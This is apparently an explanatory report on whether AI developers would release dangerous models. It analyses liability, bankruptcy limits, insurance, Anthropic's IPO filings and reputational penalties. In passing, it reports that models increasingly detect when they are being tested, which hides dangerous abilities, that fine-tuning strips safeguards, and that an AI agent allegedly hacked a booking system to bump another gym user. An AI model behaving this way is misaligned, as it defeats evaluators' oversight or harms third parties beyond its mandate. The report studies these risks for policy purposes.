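# Would an AI developer release a model it knows to be very dangerous?

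## What does the question mean, and why do many people expect the answer to be no?

A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta, that trains AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. When it finishes a model, it has to decide whether to release it, that is, whether to give anyone outside the company access. Its staff first test the model, partly for abilities that could get people killed, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or breaking into the computers that run a power grid. The question is whether the company would release the model even if the tests showed that it had such abilities.

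Many people readily answer no. Their reasoning, which this report calls the self-interest argument, is that a company will not release a very dangerous model because the harm would cost it more than the release would earn. If the model did enormous damage, the company might not survive the lawsuits, and customers would leave long before the courts had finished. The argument is probably right in some cases, but how many depends a good deal on what "release" and "knows" mean.

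### What counts as release

A developer can release a model to different degrees. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the research that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, describes seven levels of access. At one end, outsiders cannot use the model at all. At the levels in between, they can use it through an app, use it through code that sends requests to the company's computers, or train it further on those computers. At the other end, the developer publishes the weights, the numbers that the model runs on, sometimes with the training data and code as well.

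The most important factor here is whether the company can reverse its decision to release the model. A company that runs the model on its own computers can add a filter, cut off a user or withdraw the model from everyone at once. These steps won't undo harm already done, but they prevent more. The company can also limit access to selected customers it has checked, as Anthropic did in 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model it judged too dangerous for general release. This still counts as release because people outside the company are using the model.

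Websites that host a model's published weights can take them down, which deters casual users, but anyone who has already downloaded a copy can keep it and pass it on. Bengio and colleagues add that users can remove the safeguards (the refusals and other measures that limit what a released model will do) by training the model a little further. So one would expect a self-interested company to be most careful before publishing weights. But neither the company nor most other people can see what strangers do with their copies, which makes it harder to connect a later disaster with the company.

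A company may also use a model itself without releasing it to outsiders. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) calls this internal deployment and defines it as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it. The paper distinguishes this from development because the system is already doing useful work. Employees often use versions that comply with any request, and the company may let a model change experimental code or start the training of other models, which no customer could do. Outsiders see little of this. When a released model misbehaves, users complain, researchers investigate and journalists write about it, but outsiders get no such signals about an internal model unless the company chooses to disclose them.

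*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, predicts that developers will deploy their most advanced systems internally first. If so, a company can decline to release a dangerous model and still use it every day, with fewer safeguards than customers would have had. Whether the European Union's AI Act covers internal deployment remains an open question, according to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025).

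### What a company can know

People who say no company would release a model it knows to be very dangerous usually have an obvious danger in mind. For example, they imagine that tests show the model will give anyone who asks a working recipe for a pathogen, and that nobody at the company doubts the result. Releasing the model would then be almost certain to cause grave harm, and it is hard to see what the company would gain by it.

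A small chance of a very large harm is much less clear-cut. AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022) includes the example of someone who must either deploy the largest model yet or try to call off the project. This person thinks that models will threaten humanity's survival at some scale, but sees only a 1 per cent chance that this model is large enough. They value humanity's future a lot, but less than ten times as much as their own career. To them, a 1 per cent risk to that future is therefore less bad than losing a tenth of their career. Calling off the project would set their career back by more than that, so they deploy. They know about the danger in the ordinary sense of the word, and nothing in the example makes them stupid or malicious.

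Many people in the field hold beliefs of roughly this kind. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which over half gave at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25 per cent. *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an October 2026 opinion piece in Common Dreams, repeats that figure and cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's draft prospectus warns investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". These statements concern AI as a whole, and a developer can believe all of them and still think that its next model adds almost nothing to the risk. But they show that recognising a chance of catastrophe does not,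 by itself, make a company stop.

Staff may also disagree about whether a model is dangerous. Some see warning signs, while others think the test was badly designed or the result was a fluke. The science leaves plenty of room for such disagreement. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become better at telling a test from real use, so a dangerous ability can escape detection. They also report that several companies released models with added safeguards in 2025 after tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Failing to rule out a danger is very different from knowing it exists, and the company as a body may not have recognised a danger that one of its own researchers considers plain. After a disaster, that researcher's emails will make it look as though the company knew all along.

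### Why self-interest ought to hold a company back

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made the self-interest argument in a post on X on 15 September 2026, after Amodei had called for the industry to slow down. He argued that people will not want agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) that fail to do what they ask, so "labs have a strong natural incentive to make their models ...". By aligned, he meant that a system's aims and behaviour match what people expect. Hindustan Times' *Zuckerberg rejects calls to slow AI boom* also quotes his warning that "any lab that doesn't focus on alignment will fall behind". As Mathur (2026) reports in *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*, he added that companies face liability if their systems cause harm. His example was Meta's Muse model, which the company held back for several months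 to work on safety and security, without asking its rivals to wait.

Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, made a similar argument in an on-stage interview at a conference the same day, saying "We don't need any new laws" (Stanciuc, 2026, *“We don’t need any new laws,” Jensen Huang tells Dreamforce*). *No necesitamos nuevas leyes ni nuevas regulaciones* (Infobae, 2026) reports that he said a company should not launch a product if it lacks confidence in the product's safety, and that market forces already push companies to act this way. Infobae also pointed out that Nvidia's growth depends on selling AI systems and that more regulation could hinder that growth, which is relevant but does not make Huang wrong.

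Each man's version has a gap. Zuckerberg's point about alignment covers customers who get something other than what they asked for, but not a customer who asks for a cyberattack and gets one. For victims of misuse, he has to rely on liability. Huang is giving advice as much as making a prediction, and a company whose leaders sincerely trust a dangerous model can follow his advice fully and still release it.

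Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, give a more careful account in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They write that market forces, liability law and regulation ordinarily give companies an incentive to make their products safe.

Market pressure can push a company towards safety when both the company and its customers know how safe its product is. Customers may learn this before they buy or from what goes wrong afterwards. If they care about safety, they will buy a safer product or pay less for the risky one. Accidents also damage the company's reputation and may bring lawsuits and burdensome rules. A company that expects to deal with the same customers and regulators for many years then has good reason to spend money on safety.

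Liability law matters because customers often cannot judge a product, and because it lets injured people make the company pay. Persuasion's *The Case for AI Regulation* gives the example of seatbelts and airbags, which carmakers fitted because they knew they would have to pay if they cut corners, and because insurers and legislators pushed them. Khan argues in *Slippery slop* that laws on product liability, negligence and consumer protection already apply to AI companies, and that several judges have let such cases past the first stage. She is arguing against self-regulation, but her point also supports Zuckerberg's argument, because it means AI companies have a real reason to fear the courts.

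Regulation can act before anyone gets hurt, by requiring tests or information. Askell and colleagues think it is partly why drug companies, which also gain from reaching the market early, do not generally compete by cutting safety. In established industries, regulation, liability and market pressure have together made companies bear more of the losses when their products fail. Huang would rely on market pressure and existing law. Safe medicines and aeroplanes do not by themselves support his view, because those industries are heavily regulated.

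Even so, the argument is stronger than its critics sometimes allow, because it doesn't depend on the developer's goodwill. A large developer has a lot to lose. Common Dreams, citing The New York Times, reports that Anthropic plans to sell shares at a valuation near $2 trillion. Most of that must reflect business that investors expect in the future, which a catastrophe could wipe out in a week. Staff and partners could also leave, the model might harm the executives and their families, and the company couldn't make money if its market were destroyed. Askell and colleagues treat a company that cares only about profit as roughly the worst case, since other human motives rarely encourage recklessness. If even that company would hold back, a real one should be easier to persuade.

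### The premises

For the conclusion to follow, all of these have to be true:

1. The harm would happen and people would notice it. Slow harm can pass for ordinary bad luck, so it is worth asking whether companies in other industries have knowingly sold dangerous products, and how long it took anyone to find out.
2. People would trace the harm to the company. Customers cannot desert a company that they do not blame. Whether the loss of reputation would stop a release depends heavily on this.
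3. The company would pay for the harm. The test is whether the threat of bankruptcy would stop it, and what law and insurance can add if not.
4. The payment would exceed the gain. Does competition change the decision, by making a release worth more or a delay more expensive?
5. The people who decide would see all this beforehand. What AI developers have done when they judged a model dangerous is evidence on this point. So are the ways in which a dangerous model can get out without anyone deciding to release it. A safety framework, a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities demand which safeguards, is partly an attempt to make people look in time, which is one reason a self-interested company might need one.

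A little arithmetic shows how much turns on the kind of danger. Let *G* be what the company expects to gain from the release and *p* the chance of the harm. Let *t* be the chance that, if the harm happens, people notice it and trace it to the company, and let *C* be what the company would then lose in damages, fines and business. Considering only money, self-interest stops the release when

*p* × *t* × *C* > *G*.

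Suppose that *G* is $10 billion and that people would certainly trace the harm. If the harm is 90 per cent likely, *C* has to be a little over $11 billion to deter release. If it is 1 per cent likely, *C* has to be more than $1 trillion. If the chance of tracing is then only one half, that figure doubles to $2 trillion, about the whole reported value of Anthropic. In a dispute among insiders, the disagreement is about *p* itself. An executive who believes the optimists and puts *p* at one in ten thousand would need to fear a loss of $100 trillion even if tracing were certain, and no company can lose that much.

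These numbers are invented, and a company may fear ruin more than a simple average implies. Still, they suggest that the self-interest argument is strong when the danger is obvious but weakens quickly as the harm becomes less likely, even when the harm is very large.

### Costs that fall on other people

The *C* in that sum includes only the costs that fall on the company. The rest are externalities, which are costs of the company's actions that other people bear. Askell and colleagues give the example of a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens with a possible brake fault. A car that cannot stop could kill a pedestrian as well as the driver who bought it. They expect companies to spend too little on preventing harm to people like the pedestrian, who are not their customers.

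Customers will not necessarily refuse to buy a dangerous product. In another example from AI Impacts, someone can hire an AI lawyer for $100 or a human one for $10,000. They believe such AI systems are slowly taking power away from humanity, and they are unhappy about it. But their own purchase adds only a tiny amount to the problem, so they hire the AI and save $9,900. In a market full of people like this, a dangerous product would make money even if everyone understood the danger.

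Most buyers of an AI system would not understand it. Askell and colleagues compare them to airline passengers, who cannot check the aircraft's software. Buyers could wait to see what goes wrong, but that works poorly when failures are irreversible. The developer may also be overconfident. Some harms, such as a general loss of trust in what people read online, are too spread out to attribute to one company, and others could be too large for any company or insurer to cover. Regulation is difficult because it requires a detailed understanding of the technology and because companies can move abroad. Askell and colleagues conclude that AI companies have the same kinds of incentives to be careful as companies in other industries, but that these incentives appear to be weaker.

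Seven years later, Bengio and colleagues describe much the same market failure, with more cases. When harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, they write, companies have less reason to invest in preventing it. They cite AI systems that let people make sexual images of someone without consent, where the product's price does not reflect the harm to the victim. They are more cautious about liability. Victims can sue under existing law, and some experts expect such suits to provide basic protection, but it remains uncertain how well the law will cope. One company may have trained the model, another built an application on it and a third deployed that application before a user did something none of them intended. A victim would have to show which of them was at fault, and much of the evidence about how the developer managed the risk is not public.

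## Would the threat of bankruptcy stop a company?

### What a developer already owes its victims

Victims can sue a developer under existing laws, including the law of negligence. In the United States, Britain and other common-law countries, this law makes anyone who carelessly injures someone else pay for the injury, whether they built a car, a dam or a computer program. The victim must show that the developer owed them a duty of care, that it took less care than a reasonable company would have, and that this caused the harm. If a criminal used the model to cause the harm, the victim must generally also show that the developer could have foreseen the crime.

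Under one test of reasonable care, which the American judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, a defendant is negligent if it failed to take a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of the accident multiplied by the loss. For an AI developer, the precaution might be better safeguards, a few more months of testing or not releasing the model at all. If the developer's own tests had shown that the model would give a pathogen recipe to anyone who asked, almost any precaution would have been worth the cost, and the test results would be the victims' best evidence. The victims would have a harder case if the developer had not recognised the danger, because they would have to show that a careful company would have found it.

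Ramakrishnan, who teaches law at Yale, writes in the *Yale Journal on Regulation* that most scholars of AI liability have been hostile to negligence and prefer other rules. He thinks negligence suits large general-purpose models well, because it is flexible enough to cover whatever such a model turns out to do and takes some account of the benefits a risky activity brings to others.

The main alternative is strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) calls the choice between the two rules a core dispute. Under either rule, a court may have to divide the blame among several companies, even in a small case. In one of the article's examples, an Australian asked his AI agent to get him into a full fitness class, and the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and bumped somebody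 else.

Future of Life Institute's *strict liability model bill one pager* (2026), a campaign document, favours strict liability because the evidence of carelessness is inside the labs. This argument has force when the danger was a small chance that the staff disputed, but less when the danger was obvious, because an American court can make a company hand over its emails and test results. The document also accuses developers of using contracts to push liability on to smaller companies. A developer and its customer can agree that the customer will pay, but their agreement doesn't bind a stranger whom the model harms.

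Developers seem to take the threat of lawsuits seriously. Currier (2026) quotes a Wired report that OpenAI testified in favour of an Illinois bill to limit developers' liability for very large harms, such as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion of property damage. A company that had nothing to fear from such lawsuits would have little reason to support the bill. Moran (2026) reports in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* that a coalition of advocacy organisations, without waiting for a disaster, has sued Anthropic and other developers, alleging that they knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm.

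### The most a company can lose

If a court orders a company to pay $5 trillion, it can collect only what the company has. It usually cannot collect the rest from the shareholders, who lose only the value of their shares. A company that cannot pay the damages a court could award is called judgment-proof. The economist Steven Shavell showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that someone who cannot pay for all the harm they might do has too little reason to prevent it, because the part they cannot pay costs them nothing.

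Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, reports that studies of environmental liability have found strong evidence of this effect, but that for companies with considerable assets it only really matters in large catastrophes. According to Lawfare, Hurricane Katrina did an estimated $125 billion of damage, which a company worth $800 billion could in principle pay for, but the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, about three times the value of Apple. In the AXRP podcast episode *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil, a legal scholar, considers an accident that kills a million people. He says no plausible insurance policy would cover the award, so the company would go bankrupt and the victims would never recover most of the damages.

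The condition for self-interest to stop a release, *p* × *t* × *C* > *G*, put no limit on *C*, the company's loss, but bankruptcy does. To see how much this matters, let *B* be the gain from the release (the earlier *G*), *L* the harm, *A* the value of the company and *p* the chance of the harm. Assume that *A* is smaller than *L*, that people would certainly trace the harm to the company (so *t* is 1) and that a court would award the whole of *L*.

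If the company could pay for everything, the release would cost it *pL* on average. It would hold back whenever *pL* was greater than *B*, which means whenever

*p* > *B* / *L*.

But the company cannot lose more than *A*, so the release costs it only *pA* on average. It releases whenever *B* is greater than *pA*, which means whenever

*p* < *B* / *A*.

Because *A* is smaller than *L*, *B*/*A* is larger than *B*/*L*. When *p* lies between them, the company profits on average from a release that does more expected harm than the company gains, even if everyone involved is rational and well informed.

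*AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design* (Baker, 2026) quotes the policy writer Dean Ball, who imagines that Anthropic releases a model and someone uses it for a cyberattack that does $5 trillion of damage. Ball says Anthropic is worth only $800 billion, so a lawsuit for the full amount would take it well past insolvency. A much smaller catastrophe would already bankrupt the company, so it has little reason to worry about how much worse the damage could get.

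Suppose, for illustration, that the release would earn the company $20 billion. *B*/*A* is then 20/800, or 2.5 per cent, and *B*/*L* is 20/5,000, or 0.4 per cent. The expected harm exceeds the company's gain once the chance of the attack is above 0.4 per cent, but the company holds back only if it thinks the chance is above 2.5 per cent. The table gives the average cost of the release at four chances of attack, for a company worth $800 billion and for one worth $2 trillion. In each case the company holds back if its own expected loss is more than $20 billion.

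| Chance of the harm | Expected harm to everyone | Expected loss, company worth $800 billion | Expected loss, company worth $2 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | $10 billion | $1.6 billion | $4 billion |
| 0.6% | $30 billion | $4.8 billion | $12 billion |
| 2% | $100 billion | $16 billion | $40 billion |
| 90% | $4,500 billion | $720 billion | $1,800 billion |

The self-interest argument works when the danger is obvious, as in the bottom row. Either company would expect to lose most of its value in order to gain $20 billion, which is enough to deter it even though the victims would lose far more. When *p* is 2 per cent, the $800 billion company releases the model even though the expected harm is five times its gain. At 0.6 per cent, both companies release it. If the company has not recognised the danger, its own estimate of *p* is near zero, so the threat of bankruptcy does not deter it.

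Ball's figure for Anthropic's value is out of date. Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever* reports that the company was worth about $1.75 trillion at the close of its first day of trading, 19 November 2026, after touching $2 trillion that morning. At $2 trillion, it would hold back a model when the risk exceeded 1 per cent instead of 2.5, so it would profit from a harmful release over a much narrower range of risks. This assumes that the gain, *B*, is still $20 billion, but a company that has become two and a half times as valuable may also earn two and a half times as much from a new model. With *B* at $50 billion, it would again release at any risk below 2.5 per cent, while the harm would outweigh the gain above 1 per cent. A rise in a company's value makes it more careful only if that value grows faster than the gain it expects from its next release.

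### What the example leaves out

The most important omission is the benefit to customers. People generally buy a product because it is worth more to them than they pay for it, and the company doesn't receive the difference. If customers got another $80 billion of value from the model, the release would be worth $100 billion in all, and the expected harm would outweigh that only if the risk were above 2 per cent. The $800 billion company would still be slightly too reckless, since it would release the model at a risk of up to 2.5 per cent. The $2 trillion company would be too cautious, since it would hold the model back at a risk of 1.5 per cent, even though releasing it would do more good than harm on average. Ramakrishnan wants courts to take this sort of benefit into account.

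The example also treats release as all or nothing. A company can usually add a safeguard or wait three months, which might cost $2 billion rather than $20 billion. If the precaution removed the danger entirely, an $800 billion company would take it whenever the chance of harm was above 0.25 per cent. So fear of bankruptcy can lead a company to take a cheap precaution even when the risk is far too low to stop a release. The thresholds would also change if the harm could vary in size, since the company would pay for the smaller disasters in full.

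The prospect of bankruptcy could also make a company more careful, according to a 1990 paper by the economist Randolph Beard that Trout discusses. Money that a company spends on safety is money that the victims would otherwise have taken if it went bankrupt. The owners therefore pay less than the full cost of precautions, and in theory they could even be too careful. But how much they save depends on the chance of bankruptcy. At a 1 per cent chance, a dollar of safety still costs them about 99 cents. Trout reports that Shavell made the same objection, arguing that the effect matters less when harm is less likely, so it does not help with unlikely catastrophes.

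In the simplest models of judgment-proof companies, *A* understates what the owners would lose, because it counts only the assets the company has today. Trout describes a 2017 correction by Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric, who pointed out that the owners of an insolvent company also lose the profits it would have made in later years. This gives the company a motive to survive. In their model, a company that could go bankrupt sometimes takes more care than one that could pay every claim.

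The reply is good, but the worked example already accounts for it, because a company's stock-market value includes those expected profits. Anthropic's cash is far smaller than its stock-market value. thezvi, the newsletter of the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the company's prospectus as listing $112.4 billion of cash and $19.3 billion of short-term investments on 30 June 2026. If the owners cared only about that $131.7 billion, they would accept any risk below about 15 per cent for a $20 billion gain. Counting the future profits lowers that threshold to 2.5 per cent, or to 1 per cent at the higher valuation. The wish to survive therefore greatly reduces the risk the company would accept, but its threshold is still above 0.4 per cent.

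### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026, before it sold shares to the public. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the company warns of lawsuits over harm from its models and admits that it may not be able to insure itself adequately. Anthropic says that after a catastrophic incident, no single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", may have the capacity or expertise to provide enough cover. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* quotes a further warning that some cover may be unavailable on reasonable terms or at all, "leaving us exposed to potentially significant uninsured losses".

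This is not quite an admission, because companies that sell shares list every risk their lawyers can think of, partly so that investors can't complain later that they weren't warned. But insurers' behaviour suggests that the worry is real. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* cites a review of state filings which found that, by the middle of 2026, insurers had filed 2,369 exclusions (clauses listing what the insurer won't pay for) for generative AI in general liability policies across 49 states.

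A shortage of insurance is bad for victims, who have one fewer source of money, but it can make a company more cautious, because the company must pay for uninsured losses itself. Once the losses exceed what the company can pay, the lack of insurance makes no difference to its owners, who don't bear the excess either way. An insurer would have charged them for that risk in advance and might have demanded precautions, which is why some people want to make such insurance compulsory.

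Anthropic can pay ordinary claims and expects to. It would become judgment-proof only after a much larger liability. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that the prospectus discloses a $1.5 billion copyright settlement which the company's insurance did not fully cover. Even the full amount would have been only about 1 per cent of the company's cash and investments in June. The company has also given indemnities (promises to cover other parties' losses) with no upper limit.

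The same prospectus shows what Anthropic has to pay even if nothing goes wrong. The company has signed long contracts for computing power. Published totals range from about $450 billion to $900.9 billion, mainly because they cover different contracts at different dates. The lowest, quoted by Mowshowitz, is the Wall Street Journal's figure for cloud computing alone. Reuters used a confidential draft to count at least $518 billion in contracts with six partners over a decade. Its breakdown, in CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, also includes $161.2 billion of equipment leases connected with the chipmaker Broadcom and up to $84.5 billion for Elon Musk's xAI. Anthropic could cancel most of the xAI spending at 90 days' notice, but about 80 per cent of the total was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use.

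Fortune put Anthropic's computing commitments at $542 billion to $567 billion, the sum of $417 billion in signed agreements and $125 billion to $150 billion of capacity reserved for later, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity*. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* gives MarketWatch's estimate of up to $807 billion, which includes both firm commitments and spending that might never happen. Anthropic's own total was blacked out in the October filing.

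Anthropic then supplied totals in two amendments. The first, on 2 November, gave $895.4 billion, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing*. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) reports that $213.8 billion of that is subject to conditions or rights to terminate, which leaves about $680 billion that the company would find hard to escape. The second, on 10 November, raised the total to $900.9 billion, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). This is the best figure for everything Anthropic has agreed to buy or lease, but much of the money is not due until the 2030s and 2040s.

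### When bankruptcy is a reason to release

Holding back a dangerous model may not be the safe choice for a company that has large bills and needs a new model to pay them. Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b* explains that Anthropic's contract with Amazon requires it to spend at least $110 billion by April 2036. If Anthropic uses less computing power than that, it must still pay the difference, and it can leave only if Amazon seriously breaks the agreement. Under such a contract, a developer that delays a model loses the income from it without saving much of the cost.

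This is easy to add to the sum. Suppose that delay would itself create a chance *q* that the company fails. Holding back then costs *qA* on average, and the company releases whenever

*p* < *B*/*A* + *q*.

For an $800 billion company with $20 billion to gain, a 3 per cent chance of failing through delay would raise the risk it tolerates in releasing from 2.5 to 5.5 per cent. Each extra percentage point of danger in waiting makes it willing to accept one more in releasing. The threat of bankruptcy then encourages release as well as discouraging it, and bankruptcy from a missed payment is usually much easier to picture than bankruptcy from a catastrophe.

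Anthropic's *q* is probably small for now, because the company could hold back one model for six months and still pay its bills. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments* reports that Anthropic had $146.6 billion of liquidity on 30 September 2026, including bank credit lines, and the share sale has since brought in roughly another $79 billion. Observer reports that $70.7 billion of the data center commitments fall due in the year to September 2027. Third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, an annual rate of $68 billion.

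The company's net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026 doesn't change this, because about $94 billion of it was an accounting charge that arose when the company became more valuable. The loss from running the business was much smaller. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports an operating loss of $567 million for the third quarter, after an operating profit of $974 million in the second.

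The pressure should grow later in the decade. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that the company expects to incur $451.6 billion of the total before the end of 2030, a little over $100 billion a year. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* similarly estimates that the five largest deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers have delivered the equipment. That is more than twice Anthropic's annualized revenue in the second quarter and about one and a half times its annualized revenue in the third. The company will manage easily if revenue keeps growing as it has, but if growth stalls, it will need new models to sell just when it can least afford to delay one. Its bonds are rated BB+, one notch below investment grade, so lenders see some risk of failure.

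In Evans and Gilpatric's model, a company can go bankrupt through liability or through poor profits. It spends more on safety if liability is the main threat to its survival, but less if poor profits are, because it needs the money now. In the second case, it takes even less care than a merely judgment-proof company would. Trout notes that Evans and Gilpatric had pollution in mind, where safety brings in no customers. Buyers might pay more for an AI system that is safe for them to use, which would weaken the effect, but they have less reason to pay for the safety of strangers.

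Trout cites Nancy Rose's 1990 study of airlines and later research on workplace safety as evidence that companies with low operating margins have less safe products or more injured staff. He notes that other things could explain this, such as difficulty borrowing money for improvements.

A company that is already close to bankruptcy is the extreme case. Take one worth $5 billion that could earn $20 billion from a release. The simple condition, *B* > *pA*, would have it release at any risk whatever, but that ignores the fact that a catastrophe would also wipe out the $20 billion it had just earned. Allowing for this, the owners have $25 billion if all goes well and nothing if it doesn't, compared with $5 billion if they hold back. They come out ahead on average so long as

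*p* < *B* / (*A* + *B*),

which is 20/25, or 80 per cent. For the $800 billion company, the same correction makes almost no difference: 2.4 per cent instead of 2.5. So a rich company would refuse to release an obviously dangerous model, and a desperate one might release it with a clear view of what it was doing. Most frontier developers are not desperate today. But a developer that had fallen behind, run through its investors' money and trained one last very capable model would be, and the threat of a lawsuit would mean little to it.

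The government could weaken the threat further by rescuing the company. Trout points out that a state cannot credibly promise to let a critical industry collapse, as the bank rescues of 2008 showed, and that companies which expect help have less reason to be careful. If Anthropic's shareholders expected to keep half their money after a catastrophe, an $800 billion company would tolerate a risk of 5 per cent instead of 2.5. However, a government could keep the data centres running and still let the shares become worthless. Governments find it hardest to let a company fail when others would fail with it, and Anthropic's suppliers are now closely tied to its survival. UA.News reports that Broadcom could have to cover up to about $43 billion if Anthropic fails to pay for certain leased equipment, and quotes the finance professor Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, who warns that such guarantees may concentrate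 risk in the wider financial system.

### What the people in charge stand to lose

A company's executives make its decisions, and they have more to lose than their shares. An executive who released a model that killed thousands of people would never run another company and might go to prison. These risks deter executives, and bankruptcy law does nothing to reduce them. But career concerns can also lead someone to release a dangerous model, as they did for the person in AI Impacts' example. An executive who delays a model and is wrong about the danger will see their career suffer within the year.

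Executives might also die in the catastrophe. Whether that risk outweighs the money they could make depends on how many people the catastrophe would kill. Suppose a release has a 1 per cent chance of causing a pandemic that kills a million Americans, so the expected toll is 10,000 deaths. The pandemic would kill about 1 American in 340, so if an executive is no more exposed than anyone else, the release adds about 1 in 34,000 to their own chance of dying. That is around a quarter of the average American's yearly risk of dying on the roads, and a perfectly selfish executive would barely notice it.

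Fear for one's own life becomes a strong motive only when the harm could kill nearly everyone. A 1 per cent chance of human extinction is also a 1 per cent chance of the executive's own death. That is roughly the risk climbers accept on Everest, and most people would refuse it even for a great deal of money. This motive matters because the law offers no substitute. Weil counts extinction among the harms for which nobody could bring a lawsuit or collect a judgment. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) calls this an "extreme judgment-proof problem", since few if any parties would be left to hold to account.

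However, the threat of bankruptcy can only deter an executive who believes in the risk. Trout's 2025 article reviews research finding that people sometimes exaggerate very small chances of disaster but often round them down to zero, and that many accept the average risk while assuming their own is lower. He sees overconfidence as a particular problem in a young industry full of start-ups. An executive may also think that AI will save lives, and therefore that delay would lead to deaths as well as lost money. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that Dario Amodei spoke on the day of the flotation about his father, who died of a disease that later became curable, and about how AI could speed up medical progress.

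Amodei also said that Anthropic's stronger financial position "only strengthens our resolve to do the right thing", and that it would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe. Evans and Gilpatric's model gives some support to this, since a company with little fear of running out of money can be more careful. Amodei also has unusual freedom to keep the promise. Observer reports that he and his six co-founders would control 50.1 per cent of the votes on most shareholder matters, so investors who wanted a faster release could not simply outvote them.

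## Would the loss of reputation stop it?

A company's reputational penalty is the business it loses because customers, staff, investors or partners trust it less. In the condition *p* × *t* × *C* > *G*, *C* is the company's total loss, which includes this penalty as well as fines and damages and cannot exceed what the company is worth. Customers can leave long before a court rules against the company, and they don't have to prove anything. A company can therefore suffer a reputational penalty even when it owes no fines or damages, for instance because its victims cannot prove fault or have each lost too little to sue.

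### How a company loses business

For a damaged reputation to hurt the company, people must first notice the harm and trace it to the company, which happens with probability *t*. Those who hear about it must then change how they deal with the company. Customers switch or ask for a lower price, staff resign or turn down offers, and lenders want more interest. If nobody whose business matters to the company cares enough to act, it loses nothing.

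Customers who can switch developers protect themselves much better than they protect strangers. Suppose a bank pays $1 million a year for an AI system that is worth $1.3 million to it. A rival's system costs the same and is worth $1.2 million, so the bank gains $100,000 a year by staying. Then an accident at another bank reveals a 2 per cent chance each year that the system will cost its user $10 million. That is an expected loss of $200,000 a year, so the bank switches. If the $10 million of damage would instead fall on strangers, the bank would still gain $100,000 a year by staying. It would stay unless its managers would give up that money to avoid being involved, or feared that the bank's own customers would object.

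Many people do care about strangers, and the engineers who built the model may care more than most. Customers can also learn about their own risk from an accident that hurts a stranger. If an agent breaks into another company's computers without being told to, a customer may reasonably wonder what it would do inside their own network. But if a model helps a terrorist make a pathogen because he asked it to, it has worked normally from the customer's point of view. So reputation probably restrains a company more when its models misbehave than when they obey the wrong person.

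### What share prices show

Economists estimate reputational penalties with event studies, which compare a company's share price after some news with what it would probably have been otherwise. Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, calculate for each day

abnormal return = *R* − (*α* + *βM*),

where *R* is the return on the company's shares and *M* is the return on the whole market. The numbers *α* and *β* describe how the shares usually move with the market, and the economists estimate them from the 260 trading days before the news. They then add up the abnormal returns over three days and subtract any fine or compensation. If a company loses £30 million more than the market explains and the regulator fines it £3 million, they count the other £27 million as lost reputation.

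News of misconduct usually comes out in pieces over several years, which makes the loss of reputation hard to measure. Armour and colleagues avoided this problem by using British cases from 2001 to January 2011, when regulators normally kept an investigation secret until they could announce the offence and the penalty together. They began with 341 cases and kept 40, after dropping those about individuals or unlisted companies and any in which the news had leaked, the compensation was uncertain or something else had happened to the company that week.

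In the 26 cases where the company had wronged its customers or investors, for example by selling unsuitable products, its shares fell by 2.62 per cent on average. In the 14 where it had wronged third parties, for example by failing to check for money laundering, they rose by 0.24 per cent, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. Over the whole sample, reputational losses were nearly nine times the fines. When the economists restored most of the listed-company cases they had dropped, bringing the total to 80, the pattern was the same but weaker, with a fall of 1.32 per cent in the first group and a rise of 0.12 per cent in the second.

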